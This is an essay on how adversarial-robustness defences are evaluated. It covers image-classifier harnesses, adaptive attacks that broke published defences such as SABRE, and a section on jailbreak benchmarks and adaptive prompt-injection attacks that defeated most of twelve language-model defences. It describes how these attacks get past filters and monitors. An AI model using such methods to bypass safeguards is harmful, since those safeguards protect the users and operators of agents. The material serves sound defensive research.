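A checkpoint is only a file of numbers, so whoever ports it has to rebuild the code around it. Croce and colleagues say this takes time even when a defence's authors have released everything, because models differ in small details of architecture and how they scale their inputs.

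Input scaling can change the threat model without anyone noticing. AutoAttack takes pixel values x between 0 and 1, but many teams train on values normalised by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Suppose a team trained its network on u = (x − 0.5)/0.25. A pixel with brightness 100 out of 255 has x = 0.392 and u = −0.431, which is outside AutoAttack's range.

If the person porting the model puts the normalisation inside the attacked function, the harness attacks h(x) = f((x − 0.5)/0.25). The cap of 8/255 then applies to x, so a pixel with brightness 100 can move between 92 and 108, which matches the threat model.

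Now suppose the harness normalises the images first and then attacks f directly, with the same ε = 8/255. The cap then applies to u. Since x = 0.5 + 0.25u, a change of 8/255 in u changes x by only 2/255, and the brightness can move only between 98 and 102. The attacker has a quarter of the intended budget, so the model will probably look more robust than it is. Accuracy on unaltered images stays the same, so checking it does not reveal the mistake. AutoAttack also prints the largest perturbation it used, but it measures the change in u, so it prints 0.031 as usual.

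If the harness also clips its inputs to the range from 0 to 1, as AutoAttack does, the attack can instead change the image by more than the limit allows. The value u = −0.431 becomes 0, a brightness of 127.5. The pixel has then moved 27.5 steps when the limit is eight, so the model may fail on images that the threat model does not allow. A tester can catch both errors by converting the attacked images back to brightness values and comparing them with the originals.

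Resizing and cropping are harder to standardise. ImageNet models take images of different sizes, so attackers can change more pixel values in some than in others. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues treat image size as part of a defence's design and give every model the same ε, though they acknowledge that the attacks' search spaces are then not fully comparable. They also saw one ImageNet model's accuracy on unaltered images differ by up to 0.16%, or eight images in 5,000, between software library versions, and they now fix the versions.

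A common harness can have bugs of its own. Until May 2022, RobustBench enlarged and cropped a set of corrupted ImageNet images that were already the right size. When the maintainers removed this step, the first and second models in the ranking for those images changed places. The bug had affected every score, but one repair corrected them all, which could not have happened if each model had been tested with its authors' own code.

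Batching matters when a model's output for one image depends on the other images in its batch, as in the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues. AutoAttack drops each image once an attack has succeeded on it, so later attacks run on different batches. Freezing the batch-normalisation layers during the port removes the problem.

Randomness in the attack is a minor concern. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy never exceeded 0.018 percentage points.

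Access to gradients can be the hardest part of a port. If a defence cleans the image before classifying it, the cleaning step belongs inside the attacked function, and gradients have to pass through it. When they can't, the person doing the port must write a substitute, and the evaluation is no longer standard. Putting the cleaning step outside avoids this problem, but the attack then changes the cleaned image, which a real attacker does not control.

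The harness's attacks need checking too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that the same named attack can vary widely in strength between software libraries.

### Whether a fixed attack is enough

The usual objection to a common harness is that its attack is fixed rather than adapted to each defence. Researchers who know the test may also favour defences that happen to resist it, without intending to cheat. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and the RobustBench README describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as "complementary to each other".

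On 2 April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard listed 98 defences for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, along with one ordinary model for comparison. The top model's best known robust accuracy was 73.71%, and the newest entries dated from 2024. *VanillaBench*, a study from July 2026, still calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. The top-ranked model is therefore the best of those submitted, most of them some years ago.

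Four leaderboard entries, three for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), show the effect of relying on AutoAttack alone. Each adds a component to a model already on the list. Three add an operation called MeanSparse, and one adds a neural ODE, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

| Modified model | Original model, best known | Modified model, AutoAttack | Modified model, best known |
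|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All four additions improved on their original models under AutoAttack, and the first would top the CIFAR-10 list, but all four score below those models under stronger attacks. The stronger attack on MeanSparse was APGD with a BPDA gradient. For the neural ODE, reusing adversarial examples made for the original model was enough. RobustBench flags the neural ODE's AutoAttack score as potentially unreliable, but not the three MeanSparse scores.

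The additions may not have made the models weaker, since all these figures are upper bounds and someone may still find a better attack on the originals. But the apparent gains have disappeared. AutoAttack had reported improvements of between one and five percentage points, and differences of that size decide rankings near the top of the list.

Such corrections are rare. For 82 of the 98 CIFAR-10 defences, the best known accuracy is AutoAttack's figure. The other 16 have a lower figure, which for 12 of them comes from the defence's original evaluation. In 11 of those 12, it is at most 0.13 percentage points below AutoAttack's. The remaining four lower figures are listed as coming from other evaluations, and RobustBench's maintainers ran one of these, on k-Winners-Take-All.

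This may not matter for many entries, since most are ordinary networks with some form of adversarial training, and AutoAttack seems to come close to the strongest possible attack on those. On the model by Mądry and colleagues, which researchers have attacked for years, Croce and colleagues found that the three best attacks were within 0.07 percentage points of each other. The risk is greater for a model with an unusual component, on which a fixed attack has not been tested as thoroughly.

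RobustBench's maintainers respect AutoAttack's stated limit and rank models accordingly, but most people who submit models run only AutoAttack, which is all the rules require. Readers may also overlook evaluations beyond AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as a leaderboard of models "evaluated under AutoAttack", although RobustBench doesn't rank models by its AutoAttack column.

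### Harnesses for language models

Researchers who test language models have a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. A jailbreak can be any text, so there is no natural equivalent of the ε-ball, and someone has to judge whether each reply counts as a success. A harness therefore has to standardise much more of the measurement.

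HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, fixes a list of harmful requests, the length of the replies that models generate, and the classifier that scores those replies. Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. If one tester stops a reply after a few dozen words and another lets it continue, the harmful part may appear only in the second transcript. Earlier papers had used different lengths, so their figures were not comparable.

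Chao and colleagues, including several of the people behind RobustBench, released JailbreakBench later in 2024. It has 100 harmful requests and fixes the system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), the conversation format and the judge. It also stores successful prompts so that other researchers can rerun an attack without reimplementing it.

Both projects leave the defence's design and settings to its authors. For instance, a filter that rejects strange-looking text needs a threshold, and a strict one blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests on similar subjects, which help identify defences that score well by refusing too much.

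Stored prompts make an attack easy to repeat, but they are even less adaptive than AutoAttack, which runs a new search on every model. When Chao and colleagues first compared defences, they replayed prompts that attackers developed against the undefended models. A defence can stop those prompts because it is sound, or because nobody wrote them to beat that defence.

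## The case for rewriting the attack for each defence

A fixed attack shows only whether a defence withstands that attack. Researchers usually claim much more for a defence: that no attacker within the threat model can succeed. For an image classifier, this means that f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ε-ball around x. The claim covers every point in the ball, however an attacker finds it, so a tester can use any search method to refute it.

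Researchers who rewrite the attack for each defence therefore think a test is fair if the tester tries equally hard to break each one, whatever code that takes. They agree with Zimmermann and colleagues that a tester should change the defence as little as possible, because its authors made their claim only about that defence. But they think it is a mistake to limit changes to the attack in the same way, because a real attacker who knew how the defence worked would not keep running an attack that failed.

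Tramèr and colleagues sum up the case against fixed attacks in an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust. One way is to round an undefended network's logits very finely. The rounding changes almost no decisions, but it makes the gradient zero or undefined, so PGD fails. An attacker who noticed the rounding could remove it or estimate the gradient by querying the model at nearby points.

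### Thirteen defences from three conferences

For their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences recently accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), so independent reviewers had already judged the work sound. Each defence had to illustrate a distinct idea. The researchers published results for every defence they initially selected, so a defence's failure played no part in its selection.

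Nearly all the original papers included an adaptive attack, which almost no defence papers had done in 2017. But the authors had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own defence.

For each defence, the researchers first read the paper, looking for reasons it might fail. They then studied the code, which was public or available on request in all thirteen cases. With one complicated defence, they found working out what the code did more useful than following the defence's theory. They began with simple attacks and used each failure to decide what to try next. They describe these failures as well as the final attack. Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, and none needed a new technique.

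All thirteen defences were weaker than their authors had claimed. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for seven of them, at an ε of about 8/255 (0.01 for the diverse ensemble).

| Defence | Main change to the attack | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Average the gradient over many nearby points | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Class prototypes (Pang and colleagues) | Aim directly at each wrong class's prototype | 24% | under 0.5% |
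| Error-correcting codes (Verma and Swami) | Bypass unstable calculations and change the loss | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble (Pang and colleagues) | Search for longer and add a different attack | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Include the defence's image mixing in the gradient | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Average the gradient over the defence's random masks | 50% | 32% |
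| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | Aim at each wrong class in turn | 55% | 37% |

The last two defences kept some robustness. The researchers had expected the last one to survive because it was simple and its authors seemed to have tested it properly. The researchers stopped attacking it when doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered its accuracy by only one more percentage point. Stopping there was sensible, but it was still a judgement that they had tried hard enough.

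Before publishing, the researchers who wrote the attacks contacted all thirteen defence teams and offered to share their code or the adversarial examples. Twelve teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not answer. This is strong evidence that the new attacks had not accidentally changed the defences, because the defence teams had the most reason to object and could run the adversarial examples through their own unmodified code.

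### Keeping the defence and changing the attack

Verma and Swami's defence shows what such a rewrite involves. It uses several networks that each answer a yes-or-no question, instead of one network that chooses among ten classes. Each class has a codeword of ones and zeros that lists the correct answers for that class. With four questions, the codeword for "frog" might be 1011. The defence predicts the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' answers, so an attacker should have to change several answers at once.

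Tramèr and colleagues suspected gradient masking because the defence's authors had reported almost 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a perturbation large enough to turn any image grey. They found the likely cause in the code. Each network produces a score z, which a sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns into a number between 0 and 1. The code combined these numbers, took a logarithm and converted the result into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm.

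If z is 20, the sigmoid gives about 0.999999998, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as exactly 1. The sigmoid's slope is s(1 − s), so the computed slope is zero and no gradient reaches the image. The network's answer is unaffected, but PGD has no gradient to use in changing it.

The researchers left the trained networks unchanged but removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the attack's calculation. They also replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which depends on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran each search five times from different starting points, and counted any adversarial example found at any step. With 100 steps per search, this allowed up to 4,500 steps per image, and accuracy fell below 5%.

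The re-evaluation of the diverse ensemble, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, started from the authors' own evaluation code and weights and reported the effect of each change separately. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the search three times reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to zero.

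The original step size was ε/10, so ten steps added up to ε, and a pixel that started at one edge of its permitted range could get no further than the middle. Changing one number in the authors' code removed almost half of the claimed accuracy. But a tester who stopped there to change as little as possible would have reported 26% accuracy for a defence whose true accuracy was zero.

A single line of code can affect both the attack and the defence. A detector by Hu and colleagues rejects an image if random noise changes the model's output too much, or if PGD needs too many steps to change the image's label. Their version of PGD left out the sign function, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. When a model is confident, that gradient can be 100,000 times smaller than when it is unsure. The omission weakened the attack they used for testing and also affected the detector's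 step count.

Tramèr and colleagues used the sign function in their own attack but did not change the detector. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. They thought the detector would probably have worked better with the sign function, but adding it would have created a new defence. Hu and colleagues told them they had left it out on purpose. Hu and colleagues' paper did not define PGD, so somebody who reimplemented the defence from the paper would probably have used the standard version and tested a detector that they never proposed.

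Rewriting the attack can leave the original result unexplained. One speech-recognition defence was published without its attack code, so the researchers wrote an attack from the paper's description. It succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed against an undefended system. They suspected an error in the original evaluation but had no code to check.

### Twelve language-model defences

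Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same approach to defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads while working for someone, such as an email, and it gets the model to act against that person's wishes. The researchers argue that people who test these defences have overlooked what image researchers learned. Most replay a fixed list of old prompts or briefly run a general attack not adapted to the defence.

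The researchers tested twelve defences of four kinds: added prompts, extra training, filters, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. The original papers had no common evaluation, so the researchers evaluated each defence as its paper had and added some further benchmarks. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past some of the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

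The researchers reused evaluation protocols more than code. They implemented two of the prompt-based defences themselves in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model uses tools such as email and a calendar. Those defences do little more than mark or repeat text, so reimplementing them leaves less room for error than porting an image defence.

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on one model when the attacker had no information about the defence. When the attacker knew MELON's paper and code, the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

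Knowing the defence also helps attackers when the defence protects images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested attacks on images of web pages that AI agents read. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. With random noise as the defence, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

The gap between the old and new figures for language models does not by itself show how much a defence contributes, because the undefended model may already resist the old prompts. Nasr and colleagues compare several defences with the undefended model on AgentDojo. The table gives attack success rates, where "fixed" means one standard injection template and "adaptive" means an automated attack that may query the system up to 800 times.

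| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

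The fixed template failed against GPT-5 Mini with no defence in place. Anyone who tested a defence only on that model and template would have measured an attack success rate of zero even if the defence did nothing.

The defences did not all fail equally under adaptive attack. PromptGuard made no difference on GPT-5 Mini, but PIGuard reduced the attack's success rate by more than a quarter on both models. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would produce a high success rate on that model too.

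They left out defences that make the system settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the scenarios they chose, an injection could not affect such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. They point out that these defences suit only some tasks, but leaving them out makes the result look more general than it is. The failure of all twelve defences they tested is strong evidence against the evaluations in those papers, but weak evidence about defences built on a different principle.

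Later evidence is more mixed. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten prompt-injection defences with a lower-budget adaptive attack and found that some still gave protection, especially system-level ones. On an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept a fixed attack's success rate close to zero. The adaptive attack succeeded against four of them but not against the fifth, Progent. That is encouraging for Progent, but because the attack had a small budget, the result is weaker evidence than surviving a determined attempt would be.

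### Agents and untidy research code

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could carry them out. Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and was asked to produce adversarial examples.

The researchers started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed clearly different image defences and had public code. They spent up to a few hours on each and could reproduce only 46. They stress that this does not make the other papers wrong, since the usual problems were outdated software libraries and missing instructions. The 46 papers gave them 51 implementations, some by the original authors and some by others. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defences to make them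 easy to analyse.

An agent succeeded if it reduced a model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. In a later version of the study, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents broke far more of the simplified defences than the real ones. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, the agent broke 75% of the simplified defences and 13% of the real ones. With the newer Claude Opus 4, it broke 79% and 30%. The best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

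In the earlier version, one agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed on 40 of the 51 real implementations. In 20 of them, it could not build a working function that took an image and returned the defence's class probabilities. In nine more, it could not obtain a gradient, and in another nine it obtained one but could not use it for a successful one-step attack. In the last two, it could not extend the attack to many steps. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in version 1 of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, largely because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

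Half of that agent's failures therefore came before it had attacked anything. A published figure can survive because testers give up early on code that is hard to run or modify. This accidental protection would not stop a determined attacker, who could rewrite the awkward parts. Experienced human researchers also failed to get the code working for 165 of the 211 papers in the time they allowed.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of code quality, because the simplified defences are not versions of the real ones. Some of the real defences may be harder to break for reasons unrelated to their code. Carlini and colleagues also warn against treating an agent's success as a definitive break, since they may have used poor settings or a simplified version of some defences.

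The claim that nobody can automate this work looks weaker than it did in 2020, and the models in these tests are no longer new. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to a library of existing attacks on language models devised new ones that outperformed more than 30 published methods, but they did much worse without the library. Improving known attacks is also a somewhat different task from working out why an unfamiliar defence fails. Still, the agents that Carlini and colleagues first tested cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If better agents cost about the same, testers could develop a separate attack for every defence, with the same budget for each.

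### When some defences get more effort than others

For now, testers who rewrite their attacks spend more effort on some defences than on others, which makes the results hard to compare. If experts spend two weeks on one defence and an afternoon on another, the difference in scores may reflect only the time spent. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, and they accept that their figures are therefore not necessarily comparable.

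The contest shows how much an attack's success rate can depend on who is attacking. Participants attacked the same task with and without a defence, and did not know whether one was present. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but it is at least as likely that different people took part or that they had more practice. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack tried, the contestants as a group succeeded in every one, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. The best contestant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

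Supporters of rewriting can reply that, for a defence with fixed outputs, each measured accuracy is only an upper bound. Verma and Swami claimed 57%, and an attack within their threat model left less than 5%. That refutes the claim however much effort went into attacking other defences. But if two defences still have 37% and 20% accuracy after different attacks, we can't conclude that the first is better, because a stronger attack might reverse the order. The reply is sound, but accepting it means giving up on ranking defences, which someone choosing between them needs to do.

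Comparing a defended model with the same kind of model without the defence is often more useful. Under the new attack, mixup inference had 43.9% accuracy, and its underlying model had 42.5% without it. ME-Net combined with adversarial training had 32%, while adversarial training alone gave more than 40%. The figures for the simpler models are also upper bounds, so the reliability of these comparisons depends on how strong the attacks on those models were. Ordinary adversarially trained networks are a fairly safe baseline, because different strong attacks tend to give similar accuracies on them.

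Random outputs complicate the reply about bounds. One of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier by Li and colleagues, mislabelled unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. On handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial examples that each worked about 90% of the time. To find out why the examples sometimes failed, the researchers fixed the classifier's random choices. The attack then worked every time, and the classifier's normal accuracy was unchanged.

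There is no standard measure of how hard someone tried to break a defence, and researchers can meet the demand for an adaptive attack on their own defence without trying very hard. *APEX* (2026) proposes a defence for AI agents and tries the ready-made attack from *AutoDojo* on it. The attack did little better than the original fixed ones, so the paper leaves it out of the reported adaptive tests on the grounds that it added little pressure. The paper discloses this in an appendix and says that a broader test would need stronger attacks. The weak result might mean that the defence is good or that the attack did not suit it, and only an attack written for that defence could help show which.

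## How far small code changes move results for image classifiers

A small change to someone's code can greatly change the results of their evaluation. For some image classifiers, a single line of code makes the difference between a robust accuracy above 90% and one near zero. Minimal integration is attractive partly because small edits seem to change an evaluation only slightly, but the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Whether the edit changes the attack, the defence or the measurement matters much more.

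### Four one-line edits to the attack on SABRE

SABRE, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters and reconstructs an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted their paper in 2024. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, then broke four successive releases of SABRE's code with one small edit to each.

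He had reason to be suspicious before he opened the code. In a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, he points out that the paper claims over 60% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.5. At that ε, an attacker can turn every image grey, so no model can beat the 10% accuracy of random guessing. On a set of spoken commands, SABRE's reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps.

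| Release | Carlini's edit | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Remove a gradient wrapper | CIFAR-10: 93% (the paper's figure under PGD) | MNIST and CIFAR-10: 0% |
| Second | Insert a gradient wrapper | Not given | MNIST: about 79%; CIFAR-10: 0% |
| Third (May 2024) | Comment out a rounding step during the attack | CIFAR-10: 90% | CIFAR-10: 0% |
| Fourth (June 2024) | Put a minus sign before the step size | CIFAR-10: 100% | CIFAR-10: 4% |

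The first release wrapped SABRE's cleaning step, p, in BPDA, a technique that substitutes a smooth function for a component with no useful gradient. By the chain rule, PGD needs the gradient Jₚ(x)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss at the cleaned image and the matrix Jₚ(x) gives the effect of each original pixel value on each cleaned one. The wrapper replaced Jₚ(x) with the identity matrix, as if cleaning left the image unchanged. But SABRE was already differentiable, so the wrapper replaced a good gradient with a poor one. When Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the original evaluation, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%. Raising the number of attack steps from 7 to 100 reduced accuracy to zero.

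Diallo and Patras accepted that this attack worked, and released a version that first rounds every pixel value. Ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they wrote a version that was meant to be differentiable. For a pixel value x, their code amounts to

r(x) = round(s·x)/s − c·x,

where s is 1 when rounding to whole numbers and 10 when rounding to one decimal place, and c is a small positive constant. The first term moves in jumps and contributes no slope, so the slope of r is −c. Suppose that s is 10 and c is 0.01. Raising a pixel value from 0.20 to 0.22 then lowers the output from 0.1980 to 0.1978. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this tiny negative slope is enough to send every pixel the wrong way. Carlini wrapped the rounding in BPDA, which treats its slope as +1 and so corrects the sign. The wrapper that had disabled the attack on the first release was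 what the attack on the second one needed.

This second break is the weakest of the four. On MNIST, the new SABRE rounded each pixel to 0 or 1, and the attack succeeded on only 21% of images. The low success rate seems to be due to the rounding. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only from 0 to 0.3, which rounds back to 0. A 2017 paper had reported an attack success rate of 13% against rounding alone, so adding SABRE made the defence weaker, if figures from the two papers can be compared. When Carlini changed the rounding on MNIST to one decimal place, his attack succeeded every time.

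The third release rounded the inputs of SABRE's denoising network to eight levels, this time without smoothing. For example, 0.40 and 0.45 both become 3/7, so a small step changes nothing. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and PGD stays where it started. Carlini disabled the rounding while searching for adversarial examples and restored it before measuring accuracy.

The fourth release no longer had the rounding. Running PGD on it without modification raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%. Carlini reasoned that stepping against the gradient should therefore lower accuracy, so he reversed the sign of the step size. Accuracy dropped to 4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. He does not know why the gradients pointed in the wrong direction.

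None of these edits changed how SABRE labels an image in the final measurement. BPDA affects only the backward pass, the rounding was restored for that measurement, and the step size is a setting of the attack. The adversarial examples are therefore evidence against each release of the authors' own code. Carlini also sent Diallo and Patras the adversarial examples for the fourth release to check, but he reports that they would not do so despite several requests. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke had confirmed the attacks, so the break of the fourth release has less support than those did.

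### The authors' reply

Carlini prints a reply from Diallo and Patras in full. It answers his criticisms of their evaluation but not the breaks themselves.

SABRE's developers say they used BPDA simply to ensure differentiability, whatever the implementation details. But BPDA also affects components that are already differentiable, so the wrapper was not a harmless precaution. The developers also took "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and considered designing attacks specifically for SABRE outside the paper's scope. The term's established meaning is an attack designed for the specific defence. Designing one for SABRE would have required first asking whether the wrapper belonged there.

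They agree with the theory about accuracy at ε = 0.5 but reply that it does not guarantee that a given attack will find the grey image. They are right, but in saying so they concede that their figure measured the weakness of the attack rather than the strength of the defence. They explain the higher accuracy under attack by saying that SABRE filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which also removes noise that was in the original recordings. Carlini answers that if this were so, an attack that returned the input unchanged would beat every attack in the paper.

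They also treated gradient-free attacks as outside their threat model. A white-box threat model has to include these attacks, because an attacker who can compute gradients doesn't have to use them.

### Which version is the defence?

Carlini changed the attack, but Diallo and Patras also changed the defence between the times he broke it. By June 2024 there were four releases of the defence and a paper, and they did not all describe the same system.

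The paper presents SABRE as differentiable from end to end and does not mention rounding. After the first break, the authors said that rounding had always been part of SABRE and that they had left it out of the paper because it was not an important detail. According to Carlini, they told him more than once that the defence needed it and that they had omitted it from the first release by accident. The third release changed about 300 lines and again included components that the paper does not describe. The fourth was titled "refactoring with no discretization", and the authors said that it matched the original experiments, which contradicts their earlier claim that the original code used rounding. The authors' statements come from Carlini's account of private correspondence, but the changes to the code are public.

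The checkpoints were not stable either. Diallo and Patras could not supply a trained CIFAR-10 model at first, so Carlini trained one with their code and attacked that. They replied that their fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. He asked them for it six times in six weeks and asked the conference's programme chairs for help, then published on 6 May without it. The third release, later that month, included a trained model, which he suspects they retrained for the fourth. It is unclear whether anyone outside the team has ever had the weights that produced the published CIFAR-10 figures.

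Each candidate has some merit. The paper contains the claim that reviewers accepted and other researchers cite, but it omits details needed to run the defence. The first release is the version readers could download. It may contain mistakes introduced when the authors tidied their code for publication, which Carlini says is forgivable. The latest release is the version the authors currently endorse, and it matters most to people who want to use the defence.

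If critics always had to test the latest release, a published claim could never fail, because each break would lead to a new version and the critic would have to start again. But testing only the first release could make a sound method look ineffective because of a packaging mistake.

If a corrected release reproduces the published figures and matches the paper's description, it has a good claim to be the defence that the paper evaluated, and a critic should test it. The fourth release of SABRE does not reproduce the published figures. It gives 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 93% in the paper, and on MNIST the authors' model gets 10% accuracy on unaltered digits, which is no better than chance. A release that adds new components is a new defence. It may be better, but it needs its own evaluation, and its results cannot be used to support the original figures.

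Carlini also argues that if SABRE needs the rounding, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the rounding's absence from the first release cannot explain why the first attack succeeded. Either way, the published evidence no longer supports SABRE, although the breaks do not prove that every version of the idea would fail.

### When an edit weakens a competitor

Running the unmodified defence on the adversarial examples protects it from a tester's mistakes. A defence has no such protection when someone reimplements or retrains it to compare it with their own, and SABRE's paper shows how much this can matter.

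Diallo and Patras compared SABRE with adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and reported that attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained model more than 70% of the time. Carlini puts the correct figure at about 11% and says that Diallo and Patras implemented adversarial training incorrectly. If he is right, the error makes SABRE look like a far larger advance than it could have been, and a reader who did not already know the usual figure would have no reason to doubt the reported one.

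In their defence, the authors say they used a public implementation that other researchers also use as a benchmark. The well-known result comes from a model trained against PGD with 40 steps, while their model was trained against PGD with seven. They say they chose seven steps to compare different defences under the same settings.

Using seven steps instead of 40 could plausibly make a big difference. The model learns to resist the images that the training attack finds, and if the step size stays the same, seven steps cover less than a fifth of the distance that 40 do. The model would then rarely be trained on images near the edge of the permitted range, although the final attack can reach them. This explanation is likely but not demonstrated, because the reply doesn't give the step size and nobody seems to have run the two versions side by side.

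Even if that explanation is right, it is a weak justification. The number of training steps is part of the adversarial training method, and a comparison should use settings that work. Giving every method the same setting is fair only if the setting suits them all. A weak copy of a defence makes the defence look worse than it is and the methods compared with it look better.

### One attack in several libraries

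Most testers import PGD or APGD from a software library instead of writing it themselves, and the library's programmers have usually ported it from the inventors' code. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and the original authors' repositories. They tested the implementations on five CIFAR-10 models and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models.

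To compare the attacks fairly without editing them, the researchers put a wrapper around the model that counts every forward and backward pass an attack requests, up to 2,000 per image. After that, the wrapper returns a correct classification and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish without crashing but gets no new information about the model. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example the attack has found. The researchers left nearly all the attacks at their default settings. The main exception was the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose usual default run would have exceeded the limit.

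They score each attack by how small a perturbation it needs. As ε grows, robust accuracy falls from the model's normal accuracy, ρ, towards zero, and a better attack makes it fall sooner. Let A be the area under this curve for one attack, and A\* the area when one takes the best result from all the attacks for each image. If ε₀ is the smallest budget at which this combined attack breaks every image, the score is

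(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A\*).

For a model with 90% normal accuracy and an ε₀ of 0.1, ρ·ε₀ is 0.09. If A\* is 0.03 and A is 0.045, the attack scores (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 75%. An attack that matched the best result on every image would score 100%. The researchers average this score over the models.

APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, ranked among the best attacks in one library and among the worst in another. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations, it scored 97.5% in its original code and 77.5% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). With the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the changes to all the pixel values, the scores were 90.9% and 26%. The ℓ∞ gap may be the cleaner comparison, because the results table labels the high-scoring ℓ₁ attack APGD-ℓ₁, a variant designed for that norm.

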